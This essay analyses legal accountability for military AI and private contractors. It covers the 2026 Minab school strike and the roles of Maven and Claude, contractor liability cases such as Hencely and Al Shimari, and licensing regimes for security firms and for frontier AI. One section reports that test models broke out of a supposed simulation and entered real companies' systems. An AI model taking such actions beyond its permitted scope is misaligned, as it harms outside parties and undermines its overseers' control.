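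The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. Reports describe Tomahawk missiles, which neither Iran nor Israel has, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (March 2026). American officials have anonymously confirmed their country's involvement to several news organisations. President Trump, however, said in June, "I don't think it was us". In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

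The military has not published its own account. In April, investigators gave their findings to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. An official told KEYT that the delay since then was due to failures that went back years and needed more study. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the findings were still secret in late November. By comparison, the Pentagon admitted responsibility less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

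Leaks have made the basic error fairly clear. American databases still listed the building as part of a naval base. An analyst noted in 2019 that the building had changed, but the note never reached the people who prepared targets, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised by The Decoder. Cuts at the Pentagon probably made the mistake harder to catch. A former official told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped updates to the lists of schools, hospitals and mosques that the military must not hit.

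### What Maven and Claude did

The role of AI is much less certain. American forces were using Palantir's Maven system, which combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and with which weapons, according to a talk by the Pentagon's AI chief reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven at the time.

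The most serious allegations come from a Bloomberg investigation published in September. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Erfan's headline goes too far, because Bloomberg's sources listed reliance on AI as one cause alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts, and the review they described is unpublished.

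Others think AI had little to do with the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said the base would have been on a target list that analysts had compiled over many years. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Software that compares satellite photographs might have spotted the school's new walls and separate entrance if anyone had asked for that check. According to Gizmodo, officials told the New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause.

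These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People probably entered the wrong label in the database and failed to correct it, and the software passed the label on. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff also checked less carefully because they thought the software was checking for them.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The update shows that such a check was feasible, but not that Palantir should have known it was needed. Shyam Sankar, the company's technology chief, denied in October that AI picks the targets (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

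Accounts of Claude's role conflict. According to early reports, repeated by The Decoder, Claude suggested about a thousand targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military used Claude extensively in Iran but not to draw up target lists. Albergotti describes a more modest role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played at Minab. A supplier that cannot find out what its product did in a classified system can offer little useful evidence to either the defence or the prosecution.

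### Why a case against the supplier would fail

Even if Maven recommended the school using a summary that Claude had written, a prosecution of anyone at Palantir or Anthropic would almost certainly fail for lack of intent. Murder requires a deliberate killing or something close to it, and everyone involved seems to have believed that the building was part of a naval base. Involuntary manslaughter requires less, but still more than ordinary carelessness. Prosecutors would need evidence that somebody at the company knew the software was passing on stale records, knew that officers relied on the software to catch such records, and supplied it anyway. No such evidence has become public.

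Identifying a person to charge would also be difficult. Responsibility for the error is shared by an analyst in 2019, at least two intelligence agencies and the officers who approved the strike. When software is involved, its designers, its testers and the people who trained the model each have a small part in the result too. The model in use may also change between the strike and the investigation. According to Sankar, by October 2026 the Pentagon had replaced Claude with models from several other suppliers, and people building applications on the system chose which to use. Investigators would need detailed logs to establish which model had produced a particular summary.

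The gap in jurisdiction is a new version of the one Blackwater's lawyers tried to exploit. MEJA covers people who work for or accompany the armed forces outside the United States. It might reach a Palantir engineer posted to a base in Qatar, but not a programmer in California whose code contributed to the same deaths. Ordinary federal homicide laws apply mainly in places such as military bases and ships. Iran has jurisdiction over killings on its soil but no way to arrest the suspects, and neither Iran nor the United States belongs to the International Criminal Court.

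The government's willingness to prosecute is the most doubtful condition, because it would have to reveal at trial how it chooses targets and because it relies heavily on the product involved. Hudson points out in an opinion article that the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March, while the inquiry into Minab was under way. A new government could be more willing to prosecute, but the lack of intent would remain an obstacle.

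### Are commanders enough?

Many military lawyers would say that none of this matters much, because commanders are responsible for the weapons they use. Nobody prosecutes the maker of an accurate missile when an officer aims it at the wrong building. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, the 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and the 2021 strike in Kabul. Retired general David Petraeus also said he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab.

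This reply is right about who has the legal duty. Officers are subject to military law wherever they are, so the jurisdiction problem disappears, and they must take precautions to verify a target before attacking it. But the reply gives less reason to expect that anyone will be held accountable for the deaths. The military disciplined sixteen people over the 2015 strike but charged nobody with a crime, and the general who announced the result said that war crimes were usually intentional acts. Nobody was punished for the Kabul strike. The doctrine of command responsibility can make officers guilty of crimes their subordinates commit, but an honest mistake about a building is usually not a crime.

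So the accountability gap at Minab is older than AI, but AI could widen it by leaving officers less time to think. Sankar said that planning a thousand strikes in a day used to take fifty people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming eight-hour days, that cuts the work per strike from about four hours to less than fifteen seconds. These figures cover planning, and other people may have spent longer checking the same targets. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators now have very little time to review the intelligence. An officer who follows a recommendation under those conditions has an excuse that the guards in Nisour Square did not have.

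The decision to work at that speed was also human, made by senior people well before the strike. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian casualties, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". Criminal law could reach such decisions more easily if it punished the neglect of specific duties, regardless of intent. American food law already does this. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, without requiring prosecutors to prove that he meant any harm. A similar law for targeting software might require suppliers and commanders to test for outdated records and log each recommendation. Prosecutors could then charge a named official or executive who had skipped the test, if the government let them.

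## Suing the supplier: civil liability and the government-orders defence

When nobody will prosecute, victims or their families may still be able to sue, and a presidential pardon does not remove the company's liability to them. They usually have to prove only that the company was careless and that its carelessness probably caused the harm.

The victim needs a "cause of action", a law that gives them the right to sue, and must overcome the contractor's usual defence that it was working for the government. The government is immune from claims about combat, and contractors have argued for decades that they should share that immunity. The Supreme Court narrowed the contractors' defence in April 2026 and abolished an important cause of action in June.

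### The helicopter hatch

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed in the sea off Virginia Beach. The pilot survived the impact but drowned, because the escape hatch opened outward and the water pressure held it shut. His father sued the manufacturer under state law for designing the hatch badly. The manufacturer's contract with the government had required a hatch that opened outward.

The Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) is the source of the modern defence. Congress had kept the government immune from lawsuits over its officials' policy choices, and the justices thought that choosing a design for military equipment was one of these choices. If manufacturers had to pay damages for designs that the military had chosen, they would pass the cost on to the military, and state courts would end up influencing what it bought. Federal law therefore displaces state law in such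 cases, which lawyers call preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Are State Tort Claims Against Military Contractors Preempted?* (2025) sets out the three conditions that a supplier must meet:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment matched them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

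The third condition prevents a company from keeping quiet about a flaw and then relying on the government's approval. A supplier generally has no defence if it sold the government a stock model, or if the specifications did not mention the feature that caused the harm. In the justices' example, if the government specifies only how much cooling it wants from an air conditioner, the manufacturer can meet the contract and also include whatever safety features state law requires.

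### Battlefield preemption

*Boyle* concerned equipment, but lower courts extended it to services in war zones. They relied on another part of the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which keeps the government immune from claims arising from the armed forces' "combatant activities" in wartime. The act does not cover contractors, but five federal appeals courts decided that it showed a federal interest in not applying state law on the battlefield, and that this interest could protect contractors too.

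In the most influential of these decisions, the D.C. Circuit in 2009 ended lawsuits by Iraqis against two companies that had worked at Abu Ghraib prison. The court held that nobody could sue a contractor over its part in combat activities that remained under military command. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, was in the majority, and Judge Merrick Garland dissented.

Two other appeals courts adopted the same rule. Under the version used by the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and the Carolinas, it did not matter if a contractor had disobeyed the military. The Second Circuit, in New York, was stricter and required the military to have specifically authorised or directed the action that caused the harm.

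### The bombing at Bagram

On Veterans Day 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, an Afghan employee at Bagram Airfield, wore a suicide vest as he walked towards a five-kilometre race on the base. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, Nayeb detonated the vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded seventeen. It fractured Hencely's skull and left him permanently disabled. The Army concluded that Hencely had probably prevented a far worse attack.

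The military was partly responsible for Nayeb's presence. Its "Afghan First" programme required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, and the military approved Nayeb despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. A subcontractor of the American logistics company Fluor then hired him to work in a vehicle yard.

But the Army's investigation blamed Fluor most. Base rules required the company to escort workers like Nayeb and keep them in constant view whenever they left their work site. Fluor's supervisors were unsure whose job that was. They let Nayeb borrow tools he did not need for his work, and he used them to build the bomb on the base. After his shift, Fluor relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee instead of walking him to the exit. Nayeb was missing for nearly an hour before the attack.

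Hencely could not sue the Army, so in 2019 he sued Fluor in South Carolina for negligence. Two courts rejected the claim because of battlefield preemption. On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Hencely.

The Supreme Court held in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) that a contractor has this protection only for conduct the government ordered or authorised. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, pointed out that the Army had required Fluor to hire Afghans but had never told it to leave one of them unsupervised, so Fluor could have obeyed both its contract and South Carolina law. He compared the contract to the one for the air conditioner, borrowing the point from Garland's 2009 dissent.

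Thomas also relied on much older cases. In 1940 the Court protected a company that had washed away part of a landowner's property while building dikes on the Missouri River, because the government had validly authorised the work. In 1804, however, the Court made a naval captain pay for seizing a Danish ship, because the orders he followed went beyond what Congress allowed. An order may therefore be no defence if the government had no power to give it.

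Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Kavanaugh and Chief Justice John Roberts, argued in dissent that the Constitution leaves war entirely to the federal government. Fluor had said it would blame the military at trial, so jurors would probably have to consider whether the Army should have let a former Taliban member onto the base. Lawyers could question commanders under oath and demand secret documents. Contractors might hesitate over an order, wondering what a jury would think of it years later. South Carolina courts also normally apply the law of the place where an injury happened, so they might have to decide the case under Afghan law from 2016.

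The majority replied that Hencely's claim concerned Fluor's failures, and that even the Fourth Circuit had thought a court could decide it without judging military decisions. But a court could not assess Fluor's defence without judging them, so Alito was probably right that the trial will examine the Army's choices. It is less clear that this justifies protecting a company that the Army itself blamed. If Congress thinks such trials do too much damage, it can ban them, as it did for contractors that carried out atomic weapons tests.

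Hencely has not yet won any money, because the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts. But the ruling makes contractors easier to sue. *Supreme Court Narrows “Battlefield Preemption” for Government Contractors* (2026), the law firm Freshfields' advice to companies, predicts that more cases will reach the stage where each side must hand over evidence, since judges will need to know exactly what the government ordered. Another 2026 ruling, *GEO Group v. Menocal*, prevents contractors from appealing immediately when a judge rejects their claim to share the government's immunity, which gives a company facing years of legal costs more reason to settle.

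### Eighteen years of *Al Shimari v. CACI*

The US government hired CACI, a Virginia company, to provide interrogators at Abu Ghraib. According to Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026), CACI's interrogators and American soldiers abused detainees there in late 2003 with sexual assault, dogs and prolonged stress positions. Some of the detainees sued CACI in 2008, and three of them, a school principal, a fruit seller and a journalist, eventually won at trial.

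After sixteen years, the detainees had two of their original twenty claims left, for conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. Both depended on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over violations of "the law of nations". In 2004 the Supreme Court had allowed judges to hear a few kinds of modern human-rights claim under this statute. Because the detainees' two claims were federal, CACI could not use the rule that had defeated the state-law claims in Washington in 2009.

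A first trial, in April 2024, ended without a verdict. That November a second jury awarded each of the three men $3 million in compensatory damages and $11 million in punitive damages, or $42 million in all. No other lawsuit by Abu Ghraib victims has reached trial, according to *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement from the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represented the men.

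The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one on 12 March 2026. CACI had claimed a share of the government's immunity, but it never argued that the government had authorised the specific acts in the case. The judges therefore rejected the defence, for much the same reason the Supreme Court gave in *Hencely* six weeks later. They also agreed that the United States was immune from CACI's demand for reimbursement.

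On 23 June the Supreme Court decided *Cisco v. Doe*. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned, had accused the American company Cisco of building surveillance tools that helped the Chinese authorities find and torture them. Six justices ruled that judges may not create new claims for violations of international law, because such claims affect foreign policy and Congress should decide who can sue. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) explains that the ruling left claims for only the three offenses that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating a promise of safe passage and infringing the rights of ambassadors.

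The detainees' lawyers then tried to save the verdict by comparing CACI to a pirate. They argued that the company had acted cruelly, for profit, without any government's authority and, since America was occupying Iraq, outside the control of any foreign state. CACI (2026) pointed out in its brief that pirates attack ships on the high seas. The Fourth Circuit agreed with CACI, and on 28 August it withdrew the March decision and ordered the dismissal of the case (*Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated*, 2026).

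The judges did not find that the jury was wrong about what happened at Abu Ghraib. Salah Al-Ejaili, the journalist, said afterwards, "We trusted a U.S. jury with our stories, and they believed us".

### Who can sue now

An injured American soldier gained a way to sue a contractor within a few months of foreign prisoners losing theirs. The soldier and the prisoners had each accused a company of acts that the government had not authorised. The soldier could use ordinary state negligence law, but the prisoners had only the Alien Tort Statute left.

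The ruling in *Hencely* is not limited to American plaintiffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that it also overturned the Washington court's test, which had blocked the Iraqis' state-law claims in 2009. A future detainee could therefore try suing under state law, though a court might decide that the law of the country where the abuse happened applies instead. A new lawsuit by the men from Abu Ghraib over events in 2003 would probably come too late.

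Congress created a separate right to sue torturers in the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, but it covers only people acting under the authority of a foreign state. *Cisco* also held that the Act does not extend to those who merely help a torturer. So an American AI developer that sold a foreign police force a system for tracking dissidents would be fairly safe from claims under either statute, even if the police tortured the people they found. It could still face claims under state or foreign law. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) reports that the Falun Gong plaintiffs are trying to continue their case with state-law claims.

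### A model used in a strike

No court has yet applied these rules to a frontier AI model, so we have to infer from the older cases how they would work. Suppose the Army orders a unit to use a model to summarise intelligence about possible targets. The model leaves out a note that American troops have moved into a building. A strike on the building wounds one of them, who then sues the developer.

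If the soldier argues that the developer should never have supplied a model for choosing targets, the claim will probably fail, because the Army ordered that use. The soldier would do better to argue that the model tended to omit important details, which the Army did not order, and that the developer tested it badly. A general-purpose model sold to millions of customers also looks a lot like the stock products that the *Boyle* defence does not cover.

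A model built to the military's own requirements would be easier to defend. The Pentagon wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. If officials had set a precise figure, the model had met it and the company had passed on everything it knew about the dangers, the company could argue that the government chose the lack of refusals. The company's internal safety tests would then be important evidence, because they could show that it gave a proper warning or that it knew of a danger and kept quiet.

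The closest precedent favours the supplier. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a warship with the computerised Aegis air defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States. They also sued companies that had helped to build Aegis, claiming that design defects had contributed to the mistake. A federal appeals court in California dismissed all the claims.

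In *Koohi v. United States of America*, Judge Reinhardt (1992) explained that the threat of lawsuits makes people more careful, and that Congress did not want soldiers to be too cautious when "bold and imaginative measures" might be necessary. This is a good reason to protect a crew that has minutes to identify an aircraft, but a much weaker one to protect engineers who have months to test their software. It is unclear how far *Koohi* still protects manufacturers after *Hencely*, but it was decided by the court whose rulings bind federal judges in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

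Even without a government-orders defence, the soldier would have to prove that the model's mistake caused the injury. If the officer had also seen the original note, or would have ordered the strike anyway, the omission made no difference. The developer could also argue that the officer's decision broke the link between the model's mistake and the injury. A claim against a model's developer over Minab would probably fail on causation alone, because the error apparently began in an old database.

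The evidence may also be secret. Hencely had an Army report that blamed Fluor, and the jury in the Abu Ghraib case saw official investigations of the abuse. The military has not published its findings on Minab, and it can ask a judge to keep state secrets out of a trial. Victims of a military contractor therefore depend heavily on the government to investigate its own supplier and publish the results.

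### Models that broke into other companies' systems

A developer has much less protection when its model causes harm that no government asked for. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that models had entered real companies' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In Anthropic's cases, the instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

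No government had ordered these intrusions, so the developers could not rely on *Boyle* or any other defence based on government orders. The result would probably be the same if a government agency had commissioned the tests, because approving a test inside a closed system does not authorise a break-in outside it. Similarly, the Army authorised Fluor to employ Nayeb but not to let him wander around the base.

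Proving the cause would be easier than after a military strike. The developers have admitted what happened, no officer's decision came between their conduct and the harm, and both sides should have computer records. The affected companies would mainly have to show that the developers failed to take reasonable care, for example by not checking whether the test system was isolated. After several public cases, no developer could plausibly claim that the next intrusion was hard to foresee, as one might have claimed about the first.

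The companies might still recover little. Many American states do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in, unless someone was also injured or property was damaged. Federal computer-crime law also lets victims sue, but it generally requires intentional access, and courts have not settled whether a company intends what its model does against its wishes. The developers are more exposed to lawsuits here than over a military strike, though perhaps for smaller sums.

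### Would "all lawful uses" protect a developer?

*Boyle* and *Hencely* suggest that accepting the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" terms would give a developer modest protection in court, though no judge has ruled on the question.

*Hencely* protects a contractor when the government has authorised what the contractor did, whereas an "all lawful uses" clause records the developer's permission for what the government does. The clause doesn't order the developer to train the model in a certain way or to skip a test, so it would not excuse a developer that had trained or tested its model badly. It would help most against the argument that the company should have forbidden a particular military use, because the company could show that the government had insisted on having that choice.

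Usage limits could also increase a developer's risk. If a company promises to block certain uses and then fails to, it starts to resemble Fluor, which had promised to supervise its workers. But a company that set sensible limits and enforced them would have good evidence that it had been careful, and if officials ignored the limits, the company could blame them for misusing the product.

Specific written instructions would protect a developer better than broad permission. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* reports that contractors will now have to show a close link between their actions and a particular federal policy. Freshfields advises them to negotiate protections in advance and to keep detailed records of government directions. A developer that followed this advice might ask the Pentagon to approve each of its safeguards, test results and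 known faults. That would improve safety if officials read the documents carefully, but developers could also start issuing warnings routinely to shift blame.

### Damages that no company could pay

Lawsuits encourage care only up to the amount a company can lose. The Abu Ghraib jury awarded $3 million in compensation per person. At that rate, compensation for the 157 dead whom Airwars identified at Minab would come to $471 million, which a leading AI developer could probably pay. If a model helped somebody to cause 100,000 deaths, the bill would be $300 billion. That would bankrupt the company, and most of the victims would get little. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, its managers also have no financial reason to care whether it is ten times larger.

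Insurance can deal with part of this problem. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge careless companies more, and may refuse to cover those that skip basic precautions. But insurers set their prices from past claims, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. Many policies also exclude losses from war, the losses a military supplier is most likely to need covered.

The government could agree to pay instead. A 1958 law already allows the Defense Department to reimburse contractors for losses from unusually hazardous work. CACI's failed attempt to recover its damages from the United States shows why a supplier would want such a promise in writing beforehand. Victims would then be more likely to receive compensation, but taxpayers would pay for it, and the developer would have less reason to be careful.

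Nuclear liability law offers a compromise. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has limited how much American reactor operators can owe after an accident. In return, they must buy private insurance and, under later amendments, contribute to a shared fund if one of them has a serious accident. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in the safety of the others. A similar fund for frontier AI would have only a handful of members, who would have to agree to pay for the mistakes of their closest rivals.

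## Licensing and export control

Licensing lets a government stop a dangerous job before it starts, whereas prosecutions and lawsuits begin after somebody has been hurt. The work is illegal until officials have approved the firm or the particular deal. Export control applies the same rule to goods, information and services that a company supplies to foreigners. Governments designed it for weapons, and some later extended it to people who provide military training.

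A contractor normally applies to its home state for a licence. The Swiss government's *Ordinance of 24 June 2015 on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2015), for example, requires a firm to describe the service, the weapons, the place, the number of staff, the length of the operation and any special risks. Officials check the plan against their grounds for refusal, which usually include human rights and the state's foreign policy. They can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. A firm that breaks the conditions may lose its licence or face prosecution.

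### American approval for "defense services"

Under American arms-export rules, training a foreign army is a "defense service", and an American needs the State Department's approval before providing it. Foreign policy is a sufficient reason for the department to refuse an application, or to revoke, suspend or amend a licence it has already granted.

The US State Department licensed Military Professional Resources Inc. (MPRI) to work in Croatia despite the arms embargo. Officially, the firm's retired officers taught the Croatian army how armed forces work in a democracy. In August 1995 that army recaptured the Krajina region within days, and more than 150,000 Serbs fled. MPRI denied helping to plan the attack, and no public evidence has settled the question. Officials in Washington could not easily know what the instructors were teaching.

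MPRI applied in 1998 to advise Equatorial Guinea, an oil-rich dictatorship. The State Department refused because of the regime's human rights record. According to Avant, the company then lobbied officials and members of Congress, arguing partly that a foreign competitor would otherwise take the job. The department approved the work in 2000, while President Teodoro Obiang was still in power, so the reversal mostly reflected a change of opinion in Washington. Congress as a whole had little say in such decisions, because the department had to notify it only of service contracts worth at least $50 million.

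The department was tougher on Blackwater, at least on paper. The US State Department's *Policy of Denial Regarding ITAR Regulated Activities of EP Investments, LLC* (2008) said that it would refuse the company's applications from 2 December 2008, with some exceptions. The department's letter *Investigation of Xe Services LLC*, which used the company's new name, set out charges that included providing unlicensed services, breaking the conditions of licences it held and making false statements. In 2010 the company agreed to a $42 million settlement over 288 alleged violations and remained free to win government contracts. When the refusals began, the department was still paying Blackwater to guard American diplomats in Iraq, which made it awkward for the department to regulate the company.

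American rules also apply to Americans who go to work for foreign companies. ArentFox Schiff's *US Individuals Providing Defense Services Abroad Need a State Department License* describes a 2021 agreement between prosecutors and three former intelligence and military personnel who had provided hacking services to the United Arab Emirates without a licence. They had left a licensed American company to join an unlicensed Emirati one. They avoided trial by paying nearly $1.7 million between them and accepting other conditions.

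### South Africa after Executive Outcomes

Executive Outcomes, which Eeben Barlow founded in 1989, recruited many soldiers from South Africa's apartheid-era army. In Angola they fought the UNITA rebels, whom many of them had supported a few years earlier. South Africa's new democratic government distrusted the company and worried about its effect on foreign policy. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the use of mercenaries* (2011) concludes that this disapproval was the main motive for the Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act of 1998. Executive Outcomes closed on 31 December 1998.

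The South African government's *Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act* (1998) bans fighting for private gain and requires permission for most other help to a side in an armed conflict, including training, logistics and medical services. A firm needs permission to offer the service and again to agree the contract. Each time, a committee of ministers makes a recommendation and the defence minister decides. Breaking a condition of the permission is a crime.

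Hardly anyone applied to the committee, which reported two applications for 2003–04 and refused both. In 2009 its chairman told Parliament that, as far as he knew, it had not yet dealt with the subject. *South Africans offering Foreign Military Assistance Abroad* (Bosch, 2018) puts the total number of applicants at less than a handful. The UN experts heard that much of the industry had moved abroad or gone underground, though nobody seems to have counted the firms. Other firms described their work as mine clearance or humanitarian aid, which the Act did not cover. Firms had little reason to apply, because the committee had no deadline for a decision and firms that ignored the committee went unpunished.

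One of the companies the committee refused was Meteoric Tactical Solutions. In 2004 two of its part-owners, who had been guarding Western embassies in Baghdad, took two weeks' leave to join an attempted coup in Equatorial Guinea. The committee referred the company to prosecutors that year, but the prosecutors decided they did not have a case.

By November 2010 South Africa had brought eight prosecutions under the Act and won six, all against individuals. Most ended in plea bargains. Richard Rouget, who had recruited men to fight in Côte d'Ivoire, was fined 75,000 rand after an appeal. Mark Thatcher, son of the former British prime minister, was fined 3 million rand and given a suspended sentence for helping to finance the coup attempt. Eleven other men accused over the coup attempt went to trial in 2007, and the court acquitted them all.

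A later trial of five men accused of plotting against the Congolese president also ended in acquittals, because police had gathered much of the evidence unlawfully. According to Bosch, the judge complained that the Act was broad enough to cover legitimate companies.

The Act also fails to define "armed conflict" properly. Between 2,000 and 4,000 South Africans may have worked in Iraq, but prosecutors struggled to find expert witnesses willing to testify that the country was in armed conflict. According to ICoCA's *Regulating foreign military involvement*, the contractors said the war had ended when Saddam Hussein fell.

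South Africa's parliament passed a replacement law in 2006. It would let the president declare that a country is in armed conflict, and would cover humanitarian work and service in foreign armies. The president signed it in November 2007, but it has never taken effect, and the government's *Prohibition of Mercenary Activities and Regulation of Certain Activities* (2007) is still marked "Uncommenced". A minister blamed the delay on unfinished regulations in a reply published by Politicsweb. ICoCA mentions controversy over the aid provisions and pressure from other countries. The South African firm Dyck Advisory Group reportedly fought insurgents in Mozambique from 2020 without permission, and ICoCA found no charges against it.

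South Africa still uses the old Act against individuals. Arresting a recruit at Johannesburg airport is much easier than proving what a company did in Iraq. In November 2026 nine foreigners appeared in court over alleged attempts to join Russia's war in Ukraine, according to allAfrica's *Nine in Court for Alleged Contravention of Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance* (2026). One of them, a 24-year-old Zimbabwean who had answered an online advertisement, received a suspended five-year sentence and a deportation order (allAfrica's *Zimbabwean Man Convicted in South Africa Over Ukraine War Recruitment* (2026)).

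The threat of prosecution had some effect on foreign employers. Bosch reports that the British firm Erinys dismissed 100 South African guards to protect its reputation in case their government investigated them. Most other companies seem to have kept hiring.

### Switzerland's advance declarations

In 2010 Aegis Defence Services, a large British contractor, moved its holding company to Basel. The Swiss parliament passed a law regulating such firms in 2013, and it took effect in September 2015.

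According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *2023 PSSA Annual Report*, Swiss law bans outright taking a direct part in hostilities abroad and providing services that the client is likely to use for serious human rights violations. Each offence carries up to three years in prison. Companies must declare most other security work in advance. Officials can then allow the work, or review it and prohibit it if it threatens, for example, Swiss neutrality. The Stimson Center notes that firms providing certain services in dangerous places must also belong to ICoCA, the industry code's oversight body.

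The Swiss foreign ministry issued its first ban about a year after the law took effect. Swissinfo's *First overseas ban for Swiss-based private security firm* reports that the company had planned to train foreign soldiers and provide logistical support. The ministry withheld the company's name and the reasons for the ban, so other firms could learn little from the decision.

Companies declared 450 operations in 2017, according to Swissinfo. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of the Federal Act* (2026) records only 82 declarations, from 21 companies. The department opened 26 reviews in 2019, three in 2020 and one in each of the last three years, and it prohibited nothing in 2025.

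The government narrowed the duty to declare in 2021 and again in 2025, which explains part of the fall in declarations. But the number of reviews had already fallen sharply in 2020. Perhaps companies had learned which jobs to avoid, or officials had become less demanding.

Swiss firms do at least use the system. In 2025 the ministry assessed another 68 activities and decided that they did not need a declaration. It also carries out inspections afterwards, which that year led to two criminal complaints, one of them partly about possible participation in hostilities. An earlier complaint ended in a penalty for one person for breaking the duty to declare.

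### Britain's choice not to license

In 1998 the British company Sandline caused a scandal by supplying arms to Sierra Leone despite a United Nations embargo. In February 2002 the Foreign Office published a consultation paper whose options ranged from a ban on military work abroad to a voluntary code, and included a licence for each contract. Ministers eventually chose self-regulation, partly because officials doubted they could check what companies did in distant war zones and partly because firms might move offshore.

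The industry had started organising itself while the government was still deciding what to do. By 2007 more than 20 British firms had formed a trade group, according to *Accountability and private security contractors* (2007). British companies still need licences to export weapons, but not to sell most security services. For those services, there are therefore no licence refusals to count, and working without a licence is not a crime.

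### Weaknesses that recur

| Home state | Rule for contractors | Refusals on record | Penalties on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Approval before training foreign forces | Equatorial Guinea, later reversed; Blackwater, with exceptions | Blackwater's $42 million settlement; nearly $1.7 million over hacking for the UAE |
| South Africa | Permission to offer help and to agree a contract | Two in 2003–04 | Six successful cases out of eight by 2010, none against a company |
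| Switzerland | Declaration in advance, with power to prohibit | First ban about a year after the law began; none in 2025 | One person penalised in 2025 |
| Britain | No licence for most services | Not applicable | Not applicable |

These figures are incomplete, and none of the four countries has a reliable count of firms that left to escape regulation. But the figures suggest that governments rarely refuse permission, and that they punish individuals more often than companies.

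Officials put most of their effort into approving a plan at the start, but a security contract can last for years in a war that keeps changing. Blackwater's alleged violations went on for several years before the department charged it. South Africa gave the work to a committee of ministers whose main job was approving arms sales. Switzerland's inspections are an exception, though its industry is small.

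Foreign policy also influences approvals more than a firm's conduct does. An official can reasonably license a badly run company because its client is an ally, or refuse a well-run one because its client is an embarrassment. The South African government disliked what Executive Outcomes was doing, even though the firm had worked for recognised governments in Angola and Sierra Leone. This kind of licensing protects the state that issues the licence, and it protects civilians in the country where the firm operates only when their interests coincide with that state's.

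A rule that applies to a country's citizens abroad, like the American one, makes relocation less useful. South Africa's Act also applied abroad, but it achieved little because prosecutors could not get evidence from war zones and had only a few lawyers for the work.

### Proposals to license AI

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Two months later *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described how this might work. A developer would have to meet safety standards to get a licence to release a model widely, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it.

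They thought a second licence, to develop a model, might be necessary because somebody could steal a model before its release, or a company might use one internally without releasing it. To get it, a developer might have to show that it could protect the model from theft and had assessed the risks before training. They compared the idea to American rules for laboratories that hold dangerous germs, which must register, screen their staff and accept inspections.

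The proposal described licensing as excessive for the models of 2023 and justified only for the riskiest activities, where weaker rules looked inadequate. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so they knew the technology well, but their employers stood to gain if licences kept out competitors.

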